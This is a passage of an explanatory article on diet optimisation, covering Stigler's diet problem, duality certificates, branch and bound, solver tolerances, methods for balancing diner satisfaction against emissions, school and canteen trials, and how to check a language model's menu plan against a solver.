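# Checking language models' plans against an optimiser: the case of diets that must both satisfy people and cut emissions

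## What is the diet problem, and what does a solver prove about it?

Diet optimisation is the use of mathematics to choose foods. A planner specifies the available foods, the limits a diet must respect and the goal, and a computer program searches for the combination of foods that best meets the goal within those limits. The method dates from the 1940s. Governments and aid agencies use it to work out what an adequate diet costs, and farmers use it to mix animal feed. Planners can also use it to look for menus that people enjoy and that produce low greenhouse gas emissions.

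A canteen manager can put that last request in plain words to a language model (an AI system that produces text, such as GPT or Claude) by asking for ten lunches that people will like and that keep emissions down. The model will reply with a menu and some reasons for it, and the menu may be good. But the request doesn't put numbers on "like" or "down", so nobody can tell from the reply whether another menu would have done better on both counts, or by how much.

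To put the same request to an optimiser, or solver, the manager has to supply three things: a score for how much diners like each dish, the emissions of each dish, and a cap on total emissions. These make up a formulation, the mathematical statement of a planning problem. A solver is software that searches for the best solution to a formulation, and an exact solver also proves that no better solution exists. The proof applies only to the formulation, so it doesn't cover anything the manager cares about but leaves out.

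### Stigler's diet

The economist George Stigler published the original diet problem in 1945. He asked how much of each of 77 foods a moderately active man weighing 154 pounds should eat to get enough of nine nutrients (calories, protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins) at the lowest cost, using 1939 prices.

Stigler's problem has three parts. The variables are the quantities to choose, here the amounts of 77 foods. The constraints are the conditions a diet must meet. It must supply at least 0.8 grams of calcium a day and a minimum amount of each of the other eight nutrients, and no amount of food can be negative. The objective is the quantity to minimise or maximise, here the cost. A diet that meets every constraint is feasible. A feasible diet is optimal if no other feasible diet has a better objective value, though others may tie with it. The problem is a linear program because cost and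 nutrients are proportional to the amount of each food and add up across foods. For example, two pounds of beans cost twice as much as one and supply twice the protein.

Stigler noted that there seemed to be no direct method for solving such a problem, in a remark reproduced in *El problema de la dieta de Stigler*, a tutorial for Google's solver software. So he discarded most of the foods and, by trial and error and some clever reasoning, arrived at a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans for $39.93 a year. According to Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, he did not claim that this diet was the cheapest, but he gave good reasons for thinking that the cost could not fall much further.

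George Dantzig devised the simplex method for solving linear programs in 1947, while working on planning methods for the US air force. That autumn, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards used it to find the cheapest diet in Stigler's data. Nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators spent about 120 man-days solving nine equations in 77 unknowns. The optimal diet cost $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's, and included beef liver instead of evaporated milk. An IBM 701 took 12 minutes to solve the same problem in 1953, and an ordinary PC took less than a second by 2000, according to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000).

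The clerks' 120 days of work cut the cost of the diet by only 24 cents a year, but it also proved that no cheaper diet was possible given Stigler's data.

### Ten lunches and 26 kilograms

An invented example, small enough to work by hand, shows where that kind of knowledge comes from. A canteen has to plan ten lunches and can choose from three dishes. Each dish has a satisfaction score, a number standing for how much diners like it, and an emissions figure in kilograms of CO2 equivalent (CO2e), a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on the scale of carbon dioxide. Beef scores 9 points and causes 8 kg, chicken scores 7 points and causes 2 kg, and lentils score 6 points and cause 1 kg. The ten lunches together may cause at most 26 kg. With $B$, $C$ and $L$ for the numbers of beef, chicken and lentil lunches, the formulation is:

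$$\text{maximise } 9B + 7C + 6L$$

$$\text{subject to } B + C + L = 10, \quad 8B + 2C + L \le 26, \quad B, C, L \ge 0 \text{ and whole}$$

Suppose somebody proposes two beef, two chicken and six lentil lunches. The plan looks sensible because it is mostly lentils, with some variety and an occasional treat of beef. It earns 68 points and causes exactly 26 kg of emissions, so it is feasible. It is harder to see whether 68 points is a good result. The best plan, one beef lunch and nine chicken lunches, earns 72 points with the same emissions.

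With three dishes, a person could confirm this by listing every plan. There are 66 ways to fill ten slots, and 24 of them stay under the cap. But twenty lunches chosen from twenty dishes allow about 69 billion plans, too many to list by hand. Linear programming gives a much shorter proof, based on a property called duality.

We can assign 19/3 points to each lunch slot and 1/3 of a point to each kilogram of CO2e. The table compares the points each dish earns with the total points assigned to the slot and emissions it uses.

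| Dish | Points earned | Price of the slot | Price of the emissions | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 9 | 19/3 | 8/3 | 9 |
| Chicken | 7 | 19/3 | 2/3 | 7 |
| Lentils | 6 | 19/3 | 1/3 | 6⅔ |

No dish earns more than its total price. A whole plan therefore cannot earn more than the price of everything it uses, and no plan may use more than ten slots and 26 kg:

$$9B + 7C + 6L \;\le\; \tfrac{19}{3}(B + C + L) + \tfrac{1}{3}(8B + 2C + L) \;\le\; 10 \times \tfrac{19}{3} + 26 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 72$$

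So no feasible plan can exceed 72, including plans nobody has examined. The plan with one beef lunch and nine chicken lunches reaches 72 and is therefore optimal.

Replacing a chicken lunch with a beef lunch gains 2 points and adds 6 kg of emissions, so the price of a kilogram at the margin is 1/3 of a point. A chicken lunch earns 7 points and its 2 kg are worth 2/3 of a point, which leaves 19/3 as the price of the lunch slot. At those prices, lentils earn fewer points than their slot and emissions are worth, so the best plan contains none.

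Other prices also give a ceiling, provided that no dish earns more than its price. Charging 9 points for a slot and nothing for emissions gives a ceiling of 90, which is correct but too high to be useful. Finding the prices that give the lowest ceiling is itself a linear program, called the dual of the original. By the strong duality theorem, if a linear program has an optimum, the lowest ceiling equals that optimum, so a proof of this kind exists however many foods the program includes.

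The simplex method finds the plan and the prices together. If the canteen could serve fractions of a lunch, its feasible plans would form a flat region with four corners: all lentils (60 points), all chicken (70), one beef and nine chicken (72), and roughly 2.3 beef and 7.7 lentil lunches (66.9). With a linear objective, at least one corner is always optimal. The method moves from one corner to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. Here it could go from 60 points to 70 and then to 72.

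The two prices are a certificate, meaning evidence that lets someone who distrusts a solver confirm its verdict without repeating the search. Checking it takes three comparisons and one sum. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) note in *Verifying Integer Programming Results* that, for linear programs in general, an optimal solution and an optimal solution of the dual are together enough to verify the result.

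A certificate can also prove that no plan meets the requirements. Suppose the manager asks for at least 73 points under the same cap. The same two prices prove that every plan within the slots and the cap earns at most 72 points, so a plan with 73 would require 73 to be no greater than 72. Weights that combine the constraints into a contradiction like this one form a Farkas certificate. A failed search would leave the question open, because the person or program searching may not have looked hard enough.

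### Whole-number plans

The proof so far has not used the fact that lunches come in whole numbers. At 26 kg the best plan is whole anyway. If the cap rises to 28 kg, the same prices give a ceiling of 10 × 19/3 + 28 × 1/3, or about 72.67 points, but the plan that reaches it contains one and a third beef lunches and eight and two thirds chicken lunches, which no canteen can serve. Requiring whole numbers turns the linear program into an integer program, or a mixed-integer program if the rule applies to only some of the variables.

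Every dish scores a whole number of points, so an upper limit of 72.67 means that no whole-number plan can score more than 72. The old plan scores 72 and still fits under the new cap, so it is also optimal at 28 kg, and the two extra kilograms do not raise the best possible score.

At 30 kg, rounding the ceiling down no longer proves that the best plan found so far is optimal. The ceiling is 73⅓, which rounds down to 73, but that plan has 72 points. A solver would now use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and finds a ceiling for each. The fractional optimum has 1⅔ beef lunches, so the natural split is between plans with at most one beef lunch and plans with at least two.

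If a plan has at most one beef lunch, allowing 7 points per slot and 2 more for the beef lunch covers what every dish scores, so the ceiling is 70 + 2 = 72. If it has at least two, we can allow 5 points per slot and 1 point per kilogram. Chicken and lentils then score exactly their allowance, while a beef lunch scores 9 points against an allowance of 13. Two or more beef lunches therefore leave at least 8 points unused, and the ceiling is 50 + 30 − 8 = 72. Every whole-number plan falls into one of these two cases, so none can score 73.

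In a larger problem the cases have fractional optima too, so the solver splits them again, producing a tree of cases. It can abandon any branch whose ceiling is no higher than the objective value of the best plan found so far. If it runs out of time, it can still report its best plan and the highest ceiling among the unfinished branches. The difference between that plan's value and that ceiling is a proven limit on the optimality gap, which is the distance between a plan's objective value and the best possible value. For example, before the split at 30 kg, the solver could already guarantee that its 72-point plan was within one point of the best.

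Certificates for whole-number problems are much larger. Anyone can check that a plan is feasible by adding up its numbers, but to verify that it is optimal a checker must go through many branches, as *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact* (2024) points out. Cheung and colleagues add that a short certificate may not exist. They flatten the tree of branches into a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule: add inequalities with suitable weights, round, or close a split once both cases have led to the same conclusion. These rules settled the canteen's problem at 28 and 30 kg.

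One of their examples has three inequalities in two unknowns, which fractions can satisfy but whole numbers cannot. The proof that no whole numbers work lists four assumptions and seven derived lines. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) describes how a separate, much simpler program can then replay such a list step by step.

### Rounding errors

Most solvers do not produce certificates of this kind. They calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and accept small violations of the constraints to allow for rounding errors. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, part of the manual for a commercial solver, lists default tolerances of one millionth of a unit for a constraint and one hundred-thousandth for a variable that must be a whole number. For a cap in kilograms, a millionth of a unit is a milligram of CO2e, which is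 far more precise than any emissions figure for a plate of food.

Tolerances can still cause trouble. If one constraint requires a quantity to be at most zero and another requires it to be at least 0.0000000001, no exact solution exists, but zero satisfies both within the tolerance. Gurobi warns that a solver may report such a formulation as either feasible or infeasible. A more practical case involves on-off decisions. Suppose a kitchen can serve grilled dishes only if it runs the grill, and the planner writes this as "grilled portions are at most 1,000,000 times the switch", where the switch is 0 or 1. A switch value of 0.0000099999 counts as zero within the tolerance, but it allows almost 10 portions from a grill that is off. With a more realistic multiplier of 1,000, the same error allows only about a hundredth of a portion.

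Errors of this sort can also lead a solver to report wrongly that a problem is infeasible. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) describes a set of 118 conditions, taken from a standard test problem, that both Gurobi and the open-source solver SCIP declare impossible to satisfy. An exact calculation found a point that satisfies all of them. Some of its values are as large as 1.1 × 10²⁴, which was possible because 66 of the variables had no finite limit. A menu planner can avoid this particular error by setting a maximum for every food.

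The more thorough remedy is exact arithmetic. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) treats a floating-point result as provisional until a certificate confirms it in exact fractions. For mixed-integer linear programs, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a mode that works without tolerances and can write a certificate for independent checkers. This mode is slow. On a benchmark collection with a two-hour limit, it finished 161 runs, against 342 for the ordinary mode, and took about ten times as long. The certificate also starts only after presolving, which automatically simplifies the problem, so the checker could still miss a mistake made there. For a problem the size of a canteen menu, the extra time hardly matters, though the ordinary mode will nearly always be good enough.

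### Two objectives at once

The 26 kg cap made emissions a constraint and left satisfaction as the only objective. A manager who wants both high satisfaction and low emissions, but has no cap in mind, has two conflicting objectives, so "the best plan" no longer has a single meaning.

A plan is dominated when another feasible plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The proposal of two beef, two chicken and six lentil lunches is dominated because one beef and nine chicken lunches earn 4 more points for the same 26 kg of emissions. A plan can be optimal under a cap and still be dominated. With a 30 kg cap, a plan of two beef, six chicken and two lentil lunches ties for first place with 72 points but causes 4 kg more emissions than the other 72-point plan. A solver that maximises only points could return either.

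A feasible plan that no other plan dominates is Pareto-optimal, and all such plans form the Pareto front. Without a cap, 30 of the canteen's 66 plans are on the front. They range from ten lentil lunches, with 60 points and 10 kg, to ten beef lunches, with 90 points and 80 kg. A solver can prove that a plan is on the front, but the choice among the 30 depends on how much the manager values a point relative to a kilogram. Planners have several methods for making that choice.

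### What the certificate leaves out

Every certificate starts from the formulation and its data, which the checker takes as given. A small example in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior* (Wallingford and Masters, 2023) shows how wrong the result can be. The diet must supply a 30-year-old woman with enough iron and vitamin A from black beans, at $0.36 a serving, and butternut squash, at $0.51. The cheapest solution is 6.30 servings of beans and 0.94 of squash, for $2.75 a day. A duality proof would confirm that this is optimal, but it contains only about 878 of the 2,330 kilocalories she needs, because the formulation had no energy constraint. Once Wallingford and Masters add one, the diet needs a third food, corn flour.

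Gaps like this are common in the history of the diet problem. Early formulations often set minimums for a few nutrients and no maximums, and their optimal diets consisted of extreme amounts of a few foods. One that Dantzig computed for himself included 500 gallons of vinegar. When Susan Garner Garille and Saul Gass updated Stigler's problem with 1998 prices and newer nutritional data, the optimal diet grew to twelve foods. It still included wheat flour, beef liver and cabbage, but spinach dropped out and lard and peanut butter were among the additions. According to INFORMS, the new diets still fell short on copper and polyunsaturated fatty acids and exceeded the limit for manganese.

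The data can mislead even when no constraint is missing. Stigler worried about what counts as an apple, because the vitamin C in 100 grams ranges from 2.0 to 20.8 units depending on the variety, and storage and cooking also affect it. A solver needs one number for "apple" and proves its result for whichever number it is given. The canteen's 72 points also depend on the scores 9, 7 and 6, and the proof would be equally valid if the diners strongly disliked the chicken.

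## How do diet planners handle objectives that conflict?

Planners have four standard ways of choosing among Pareto-optimal plans such as the canteen's 30. They can ask the manager for an exchange rate between the objectives, a limit on one of them, a target for each, or an order of priority. Every answer is a value judgement, and different methods can lead to very different menus from the same data.

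### Exchange rates and caps

The weighted sum turns the two objectives into one. With $S(x)$ for the points that plan $x$ earns and $E(x)$ for its emissions in kilograms, the problem becomes

$$\text{maximise } S(x) - \lambda E(x)$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is the number of points the manager would give up to avoid one kilogram of CO2e. Suppose it is half a point. A beef lunch is then worth 9 − 4 = 5, a lentil lunch 5.5 and a chicken lunch 6, so the best plan is ten chicken lunches. No other rule links one lunch to the next, so the dish with the highest net worth fills all ten slots. Above 1 point per kilogram that dish is lentils, and below 1/3 it is beef. The switch is abrupt: a weight of 0.34 produces a menu with 20 kg of emissions, and a weight of 0.33 produces one with 80 kg.

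A manager who sets $\lambda$ accepts that a kilogram of emissions is worth the same number of satisfaction points on a lentil menu as on a beef menu, and that enough satisfaction can make up for any amount of emissions.

The epsilon-constraint method asks for a limit instead. The planner keeps one objective and turns the other into a constraint, with a cap that textbooks call $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{maximise } S(x) \quad \text{subject to } E(x) \le \varepsilon$$

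The canteen's original 26 kg limit was a cap of this kind. Solving the problem repeatedly with different caps traces the whole front. The table lists five plans from the front, with the weights at which a weighted sum would select each one.

| Emissions | Best plan | Points | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 10 lentils | 60 | 1 or more |
| 20 kg | 10 chicken | 70 | 1/3 to 1 |
| 26 kg | 1 beef, 9 chicken | 72 | exactly 1/3, in a tie with ten others |
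| 31 kg | 2 beef, 7 chicken, 1 lentil | 73 | none |
| 80 kg | 10 beef | 90 | 1/3 or less |

Between 10 and 20 kg of emissions, chicken replaces lentils and each extra kilogram adds one point of satisfaction. Beyond 20 kg, beef replaces chicken and each extra point adds 3 kg of emissions. A manager who sees these figures before choosing may well stop at ten chicken lunches, because each point after that adds three times as much emissions.

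The plan at 31 kg is Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum selects it. Two beef and eight chicken lunches score one point more than this plan and emit 1 kg more, so the plan can beat them only if a kilogram is worth at least a point. One beef and nine chicken lunches score one point less and emit 5 kg less, so the plan can beat them only if a kilogram is worth at most a fifth of a point. No weight meets both conditions. Nine of the 30 Pareto-optimal plans cannot be selected by any weighted sum, because lunches must come in whole numbers. If the canteen could serve fractions of a lunch, the problem would be a linear program, and every Pareto-optimal plan would be optimal for some weight.

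The planner can find the missing plan by setting a cap of 31 kg, and any other plan on the front by setting a suitable cap. When plans tie, as they did at 30 kg, the planner must also choose the one with the lowest emissions, to exclude dominated plans.

With a cap, the manager has to decide where the limit lies. A 31 kg cap allows 31 kg but rules out 31.1 kg, and a plan gains nothing by staying well below it. This suits a limit set outside the kitchen, such as a climate target. If the manager has just picked a round number, it helps to compare nearby caps, since a 32 kg cap allows two more points than a 30 kg cap.

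### Targets and priorities

Goal programming sets a target for each objective and lets the plan miss. Each target has two deviation variables, $d^-$ for a shortfall and $d^+$ for an excess. If the canteen aims for 75 points and 20 kg, the formulation is:

$$\text{minimise } w_S\, d_S^- + w_E\, d_E^+$$

$$\text{subject to } S(x) + d_S^- - d_S^+ = 75, \quad E(x) + d_E^- - d_E^+ = 20, \quad \text{all } d \ge 0$$

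A plan is penalised only for missing the targets, by 4 for each point short and 1 for each kilogram over. No plan meets both targets. The best choice is two beef and eight chicken lunches, which are one point short and 12 kg over, for a total penalty of 16. Under a plain weighted sum at the same rate, a quarter of a point per kilogram, the best menu would have been all beef. The targets prevent that because points above 75 don't reduce the penalty.

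Planners can also minimise the largest penalty instead of the sum. With the same targets and rates, this method selects the 31 kg plan, which no weighted sum can select. Its penalties are 8 and 11, and every other plan has a penalty of at least 12.

The manager has to decide both the targets and the penalty for missing them. If the targets are modest, a solver may return a dominated plan as optimal. For example, the plan of two beef, two chicken and six lentil lunches is dominated, but it meets targets of 65 points and 30 kg, so its penalty is zero.

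Under strict priority order, or lexicographic optimisation, the planner ranks the objectives and deals with them one at a time. With satisfaction first:

$$S^* = \max S(x), \quad \text{then minimise } E(x) \text{ subject to } S(x) = S^*$$

Putting satisfaction first gives ten beef lunches, and putting emissions first gives ten lentil lunches. The lower-ranked objective can only break ties, and none of the canteen's plans tie for best on either objective. A manager who ranks satisfaction first would not give up a single point of it for any saving in emissions.

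The method is more useful when the objectives are targets. If the first priority is to reach 70 points and the second is to cut emissions, the result is ten chicken lunches. The US Army used ranked targets for its Master Menu, a 42-day plan that guided its dining facilities. *Econometric Model for Optimizing Troop Dining Facility Operations* (Manguso, 1982) describes a program with goals for food cost, labour cost, acceptability and nutrition, which menu planners could rank in any order. The manual warns that with conflicting goals "the reordering of priorities can lead to entirely different solutions".

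### Soft targets and whole servings

In meal planning, targets for energy, protein and fat often conflict, and food comes in units such as eggs. Aguilera Moreno (2026), in *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity*, addresses both difficulties by combining goal programming with whole-number servings. A user picks the foods, the size of a serving of each, and targets for calories, protein, carbohydrate and fat. With $x_i$ for the servings of food $i$, $c_{i,m}$ for the amount of quantity $m$ in one serving, and $T_m$ for the target, the formulation is in essence:

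$$\text{minimise } \sum_m \frac{d_m^+ + d_m^-}{T_m}$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_i c_{i,m}\, x_i + d_m^- - d_m^+ = T_m, \quad \ell_i \le x_i \le u_i, \quad x_i \text{ whole}$$

where $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ are the fewest and most servings the user will accept. Dividing by the target puts all four quantities on the same scale, so a miss of 10 kcal on a target of 2,000 counts as much as a miss of half a gram on 100 g of protein. This is a value judgement too. The formulation treats a 1% miss as equally serious for all four quantities, and eating too much fat as no worse than eating too little.

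The benchmark consists of 270 problems, each with 8, 15 or 25 foods drawn from a bank of 30. Aguilera Moreno solved every problem with the new formulation and two alternatives, for 810 runs in total. One alternative was the common practice of solving for fractional servings and rounding the answer. The other was an integer program whose hard constraints required all four quantities to be within 5% of their targets.

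The new method beat rounding in 66% of the problems and never did worse, as expected, since its integer search includes the rounded plan. The 66% combines two groups with very different results. When the user could leave foods out, the new method did better in 176 of 180 cases. When every food had to appear at least once, the two methods gave practically the same result in 98% of cases.

Rounding each food separately can move a meal away from its targets. For one 600 kcal meal, the fractional solution met every target exactly with 2.33 servings of chicken, 3.88 of rice, 1.71 of broccoli and 2.62 of avocado. Rounding left the meal almost 10% short of protein. The integer search kept two servings of chicken and three of avocado but changed the rice from four servings to three and the broccoli from two to five, which cut the total deviation from 0.23 to 0.17.

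The hard-constraint program found a feasible plan in only 48% of the problems, against 100% for goal programming. This gap is limited evidence about the quality of the methods, because goal programming succeeds almost by definition. Its deviation variables make any whole numbers of servings within the user's limits count as feasible. When a user wanted a 600 kcal meal containing all eight foods on a list, goal programming returned a meal of 770 kcal with more than twice the target amount of fat. The hard-constraint program returned no meal, but an exact finding of infeasibility is useful because it proves that the request is impossible and must be changed. Aguilera Moreno suggests a compromise, with hard limits for nutrients that are unsafe in excess, such as sodium, and soft targets for the rest.

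The results do not quite support Aguilera Moreno's further conclusion that whole servings have no drawback once a meal draws on 15 or more foods. In 165 problems fractional servings could meet every target exactly, and in all 165 whole servings missed slightly, with a median total deviation of 0.024. Only 90 problems had fewer than 15 foods, so at least 75 of those misses came from problems with 15 or more.

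This formulation does not account for taste. Aguilera Moreno cites the 600 kcal meal, which contains 250 g of broccoli, as an optimal meal that people may find unappetising.

### Putting acceptability into numbers

The simplest way to rule out such meals is to limit portions or repetition. If the canteen may serve no dish more than six times in ten lunches, the best plan under 26 kg becomes one beef, six chicken and three lentil lunches, with 69 points and 23 kg. The rule lowers the calculated score by three points but may raise actual satisfaction, because the ninth chicken lunch is unlikely to please anyone as much as the first.

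The numbers in such rules often have little evidence behind them. *Enhancing Decision Space Diversity in Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization for the Diet Problem* (Nascimento, Meneghini and colleagues, 2025) penalises repetition over a week, following earlier work on school lunches. Repeating meat carries a penalty of 3, cereals 0.3 and fruit 0.1. A further penalty of 3 applies if a food category comes back the next day, and it shrinks to 0.1 after six days. These values determine which weekly diets the algorithm treats as varied, but the study involved no diners who could confirm them.

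Joseph Balintfy, who began writing menu-planning programs for hospitals in the early 1960s, took such numbers from surveys. He asked how often people wanted each dish and waited that long before serving it again. His program also chose complete dishes instead of raw foods, on the grounds that a dish made to an accepted recipe is already palatable. This rules out diets like the one Dantzig's computer produced, which included 500 gallons of vinegar.

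Experiments that Balintfy and two colleagues later reported in *Modeling Food Preferences Over Time* (1974) suggested that, for most people, a dish becomes more appealing the longer they go without eating it, quickly at first and then more slowly. A fixed score, such as the canteen's 7 points for chicken, doesn't reflect this change. By then planners were starting to make preference an objective in its own right. *The history of the application of mathematical programming to menu planning* (1992) dates the first software for preference-maximised menus to the 1970s.

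Some planners still use direct ratings. Spak and Colmenero (2021), in *University restaurants menu planning using mathematical modelling*, asked 329 students about 69 Brazilian foods and used the answers in an integer program for low-cost meals. Planners can now ask a language model for scores instead. Ratings of separate foods don't capture how well the foods go together. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement, since an average of 7 can come from a group in which half the diners love a dish and half leave it.

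What people eat may be better evidence of their preferences than what they say. In *Improving school lunch menus with multi-objective optimisation*, Stern, Levine and colleagues (2023) made student consumption one of the objectives in a linear program for Boston's public schools, which covered 142 items from the 2018–2019 lunch menu. But a hungry pupil with no alternative may finish a lunch without enjoying it.

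Work on sustainable diets often uses neither ratings nor consumption. It assumes that people will accept food that resembles what they already eat. A common measure is the total relative deviation,

$$D(x) = \sum_i \frac{|x_i - x_i^0|}{x_i^0}$$

where $x_i^0$ is the present amount of food $i$ and $x_i$ the proposed amount. A pair of deviation variables can replace each absolute value, as in goal programming, so the problem remains linear.

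A diet with a low total deviation from the current one can still change particular foods drastically. The Swedish modelling study *Optimizing School Food Supply* applied two versions of the epsilon-constraint method to a year of purchases from three schools. One minimised emissions under a limit on deviation, and the other minimised deviation while cutting emissions in steps. Both could reduce emissions by up to 95%, but their solutions dropped whole categories of food or raised the supply of some foods by more than 800%, and the study rejected them as unfeasible. Limiting the change in each food lowered the largest possible reduction to 60%, and also limiting the ratios between food groups lowered it to 20% in one school. The planner's judgement of what change was acceptable therefore affected the possible savings more than the choice of objective did.

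*Multi-Objective Optimization for Value-Sensitive and Sustainable Basket Recommendations* (Asikis, 2021) scores how well a recommended basket matches a shopper's taste by its cosine similarity to the basket the shopper intended to buy. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions of the 132 products, so a basket with half as much of everything gets a perfect score for taste. Separate objectives for energy, protein and fat discourage such cuts in quantity.

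All measures of distance have a more basic weakness, because they rest on the assumption that people like what they eat now. A plan that replaced an unpopular dish with a popular one would score worse than a plan that changed nothing.

### Trials in real canteens

Optimised menus have been used to feed people for about half a century. Balintfy (1975), in *A Mathematical Programming System for Food Management Applications*, reports that the first four hospitals to use his system cut their food service costs by 10–15% while maintaining prescribed levels of nutrition and acceptability. Later users reported savings of 5% to 34%. However, the prescribed level of acceptability was a requirement the menus had to meet, so it is not evidence of what the patients thought of them.

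There are fewer trials of menus with lower emissions. The review *Interventions to Strengthen Environmental Sustainability of School Food Systems* found 13 studies of school lunch menus. Six put a more sustainable menu into practice, and five simulated one with mathematical modelling.

Eustachio Colombo, Patterson and colleagues (2020), in *Sustainable and acceptable school meals through optimization analysis*, tested an optimised menu in three schools near Stockholm, with 627, 630 and 378 pupils. The schools served their usual menu for four weeks in spring 2019, then, after a two-week break, the optimised menu for another four. The optimisation covered 147 foods and minimised the total relative deviation from the existing menu, subject to the nutritional recommendations for a school lunch and a 40% cut in emissions, in line with a European Commission goal. The amount of each food could fall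 by at most 75% or rise by at most 100%.

The solution reduced emissions from 829 to 497 g of CO2e per meal and cost 11% less. Foods changed by 15.2% on average. A professional meal planner then had to turn the solver's shopping list into 40 dishes. The list doubled the amount of potatoes, and the planner cut that back by 29%, used more cultured milk and added two kinds of bread. The school chefs made further small changes and twice replaced a whole main dish. Emissions from the menus that pupils ate were still 39.6–41.9% below the old level, but energy, iron and zinc were slightly below the recommended amounts because the solver's guarantee did not cover the later adjustments.

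Kitchen staff weighed the food every day. Eustachio Colombo and colleagues found no significant change in plate waste or consumption at any of the schools, although daily figures varied widely and each period had only about 20 school days. In the smallest school, average consumption per pupil fell from 286 to 201 g. This fall was not statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for trends over time, but that does not show that pupils there ate as much as before.

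The study measured satisfaction with an anonymous questionnaire for pupils in grades 5 and 8, which received 272 responses during the old menu and 270 during the new one. The share who rated school lunches good or very good was 36% before the trial and 34% during it, and the share who said the food always or almost always tasted good went from 29% to 27%. Neither difference was significant. The questions were about school lunches in general rather than that week's food, so they may have missed a modest change. The study also had no control group.

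The schools told pupils very little because, according to *Barriers and facilitators to successful implementation of sustainable school meals*, a follow-up to the trial, the researchers wanted to avoid negative reactions that might affect the results. The new menu had about 32% less meat but only six fully vegetarian dishes out of 40, up from four. In Finland, a compulsory vegetarian day each week led to fewer pupils taking lunch and more plate waste. Eustachio Colombo and colleagues suggest that staying close to the old menu may explain the better result in Sweden. That is plausible, and it supports minimising distance from the current diet to avoid making things worse. But only about a third of pupils were happy with their lunches at the start, and staying close to the old menu did not improve that.

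Flynn, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Dish swap across a weekly menu can deliver health and sustainability gains*, did not change any recipes. They worked in a University of Bristol hall of residence with about 300 students, where the canteen offered three dishes on each of five evenings. Students can choose only one dish per evening, so what they eat depends partly on which dishes are served together. Serving two popular, high-emission dishes on the same evening prevents a student from eating both, as they might if the dishes were served on different evenings.

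To predict these choices, Flynn and colleagues asked 70 students to compare all 15 dishes in pairs, then ranked each student's preferences. There are 1,401,400 ways to divide the dishes among five evenings, of which 113,400 provide a vegan option every day. A computer could evaluate all of them, so checking every menu was enough to prove which had the best predicted result. The researchers ranked the menus by an equally weighted sum of the percentage changes in carbon footprint and saturated fat, so a 1% cut in one counted as much as a 1% cut in the other. They served a menu from the top ten and repeated the exercise with a second set of dishes.

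Staff counted about 5,000 meals over four weeks, two with the original menus and two with the rearranged ones. The carbon footprint fell by 30.7% and saturated fat by 6.3%. The counts covered the whole hall rather than individuals, so the researchers could not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Predicted choices correlated well with actual ones, at 0.92 and 0.94 for the two original menus and 0.74 and 0.91 for the rearranged ones. But some of the observed totals were outside the range predicted for any menu, perhaps because students picked healthier and more sustainable dishes on a screen than at the counter. *Strategic menu optimization could reduce carbon emissions and saturated fat consumption* has since applied the same idea to hospital food, but only in a simulation.

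Flynn and colleagues also measured satisfaction by letting students press one of four smiley faces each Monday to rate the previous week's options. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average fell from 3.19 to 3.12 for one menu and from 3.34 to 3.04 for the other. The researchers describe this as no dramatic change and acknowledge that the measure is imperfect. Some loss would be unsurprising, because the method works partly by making students choose between dishes they could previously have eaten on separate evenings. The researchers did not optimise for satisfaction, though they had checked beforehand that the dishes' popularity did not suggest a large drop.

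## How can a solver check a plan that someone else wrote?

The check is the same whether a cook, a dietitian or a language model wrote the menu. It uses the menu and the formulation and ignores any reasons given for the menu. It has six steps, and only the last two need a solver.

| Step | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| List dishes and quantities | A menu that states portions | Reading, and questions to the author where the menu is vague |
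| Match each dish to a database entry | A food database, and recipes for mixed dishes | Judgement about every unfamiliar dish |
| Recompute every total | Points and emissions per portion | One multiplication per dish and measure, then a sum |
| Test each constraint | The limits | One comparison per constraint |
| Measure the optimality gap | One objective and a solver | One optimisation problem |
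| Test for domination | A measure for every objective, and a solver | Another optimisation problem |

### From prose to totals

Suppose the canteen manager asks for ten lunches and receives a plan with beef on two days, chicken on two days and lentils on the rest, for about 24 kg of CO2e in total. The first step is to turn this into quantities, $B = 2$, $C = 2$ and $L = 6$. This is the mostly-lentil plan that one beef and nine chicken lunches beat earlier, and we call it the sample plan from here on.

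The second step is to match each dish to an entry in a food database. The canteen has three dishes with one emissions figure each, but real menus leave more room for error. Lentils more than double in weight when they cook, so a checker who looks up a cooked portion under dry lentils will calculate more than twice its actual emissions. For a mixed dish such as lasagne, the checker needs a recipe, because the emissions depend mainly on how much beef is in it.

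Loose matching also loses information. In *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) took diets that American women had reported in a national health survey, sorted the foods into 38 groups, and used one average nutrient profile for each group. The daily totals they computed this way correlated with the survey's totals at 0.67 to 0.92, depending on the nutrient. At 0.67, the computed totals account for less than half of the variation between days, so a checker using such groups could pass a day that breaks a limit.

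The third step recomputes the totals, whatever the author says they are:

$$S = 2 \times 9 + 2 \times 7 + 6 \times 6 = 68, \qquad E = 2 \times 8 + 2 \times 2 + 6 \times 1 = 26$$

The reply understated the plan's emissions by 2 kg. The plan still meets the 26 kg cap, but if the cap had been 25 kg, a checker who trusted the stated total would have approved a plan that exceeded it.

The fourth step compares the totals with the limits. The sample plan has ten lunches and causes no more than 26 kg of emissions, so it is feasible.

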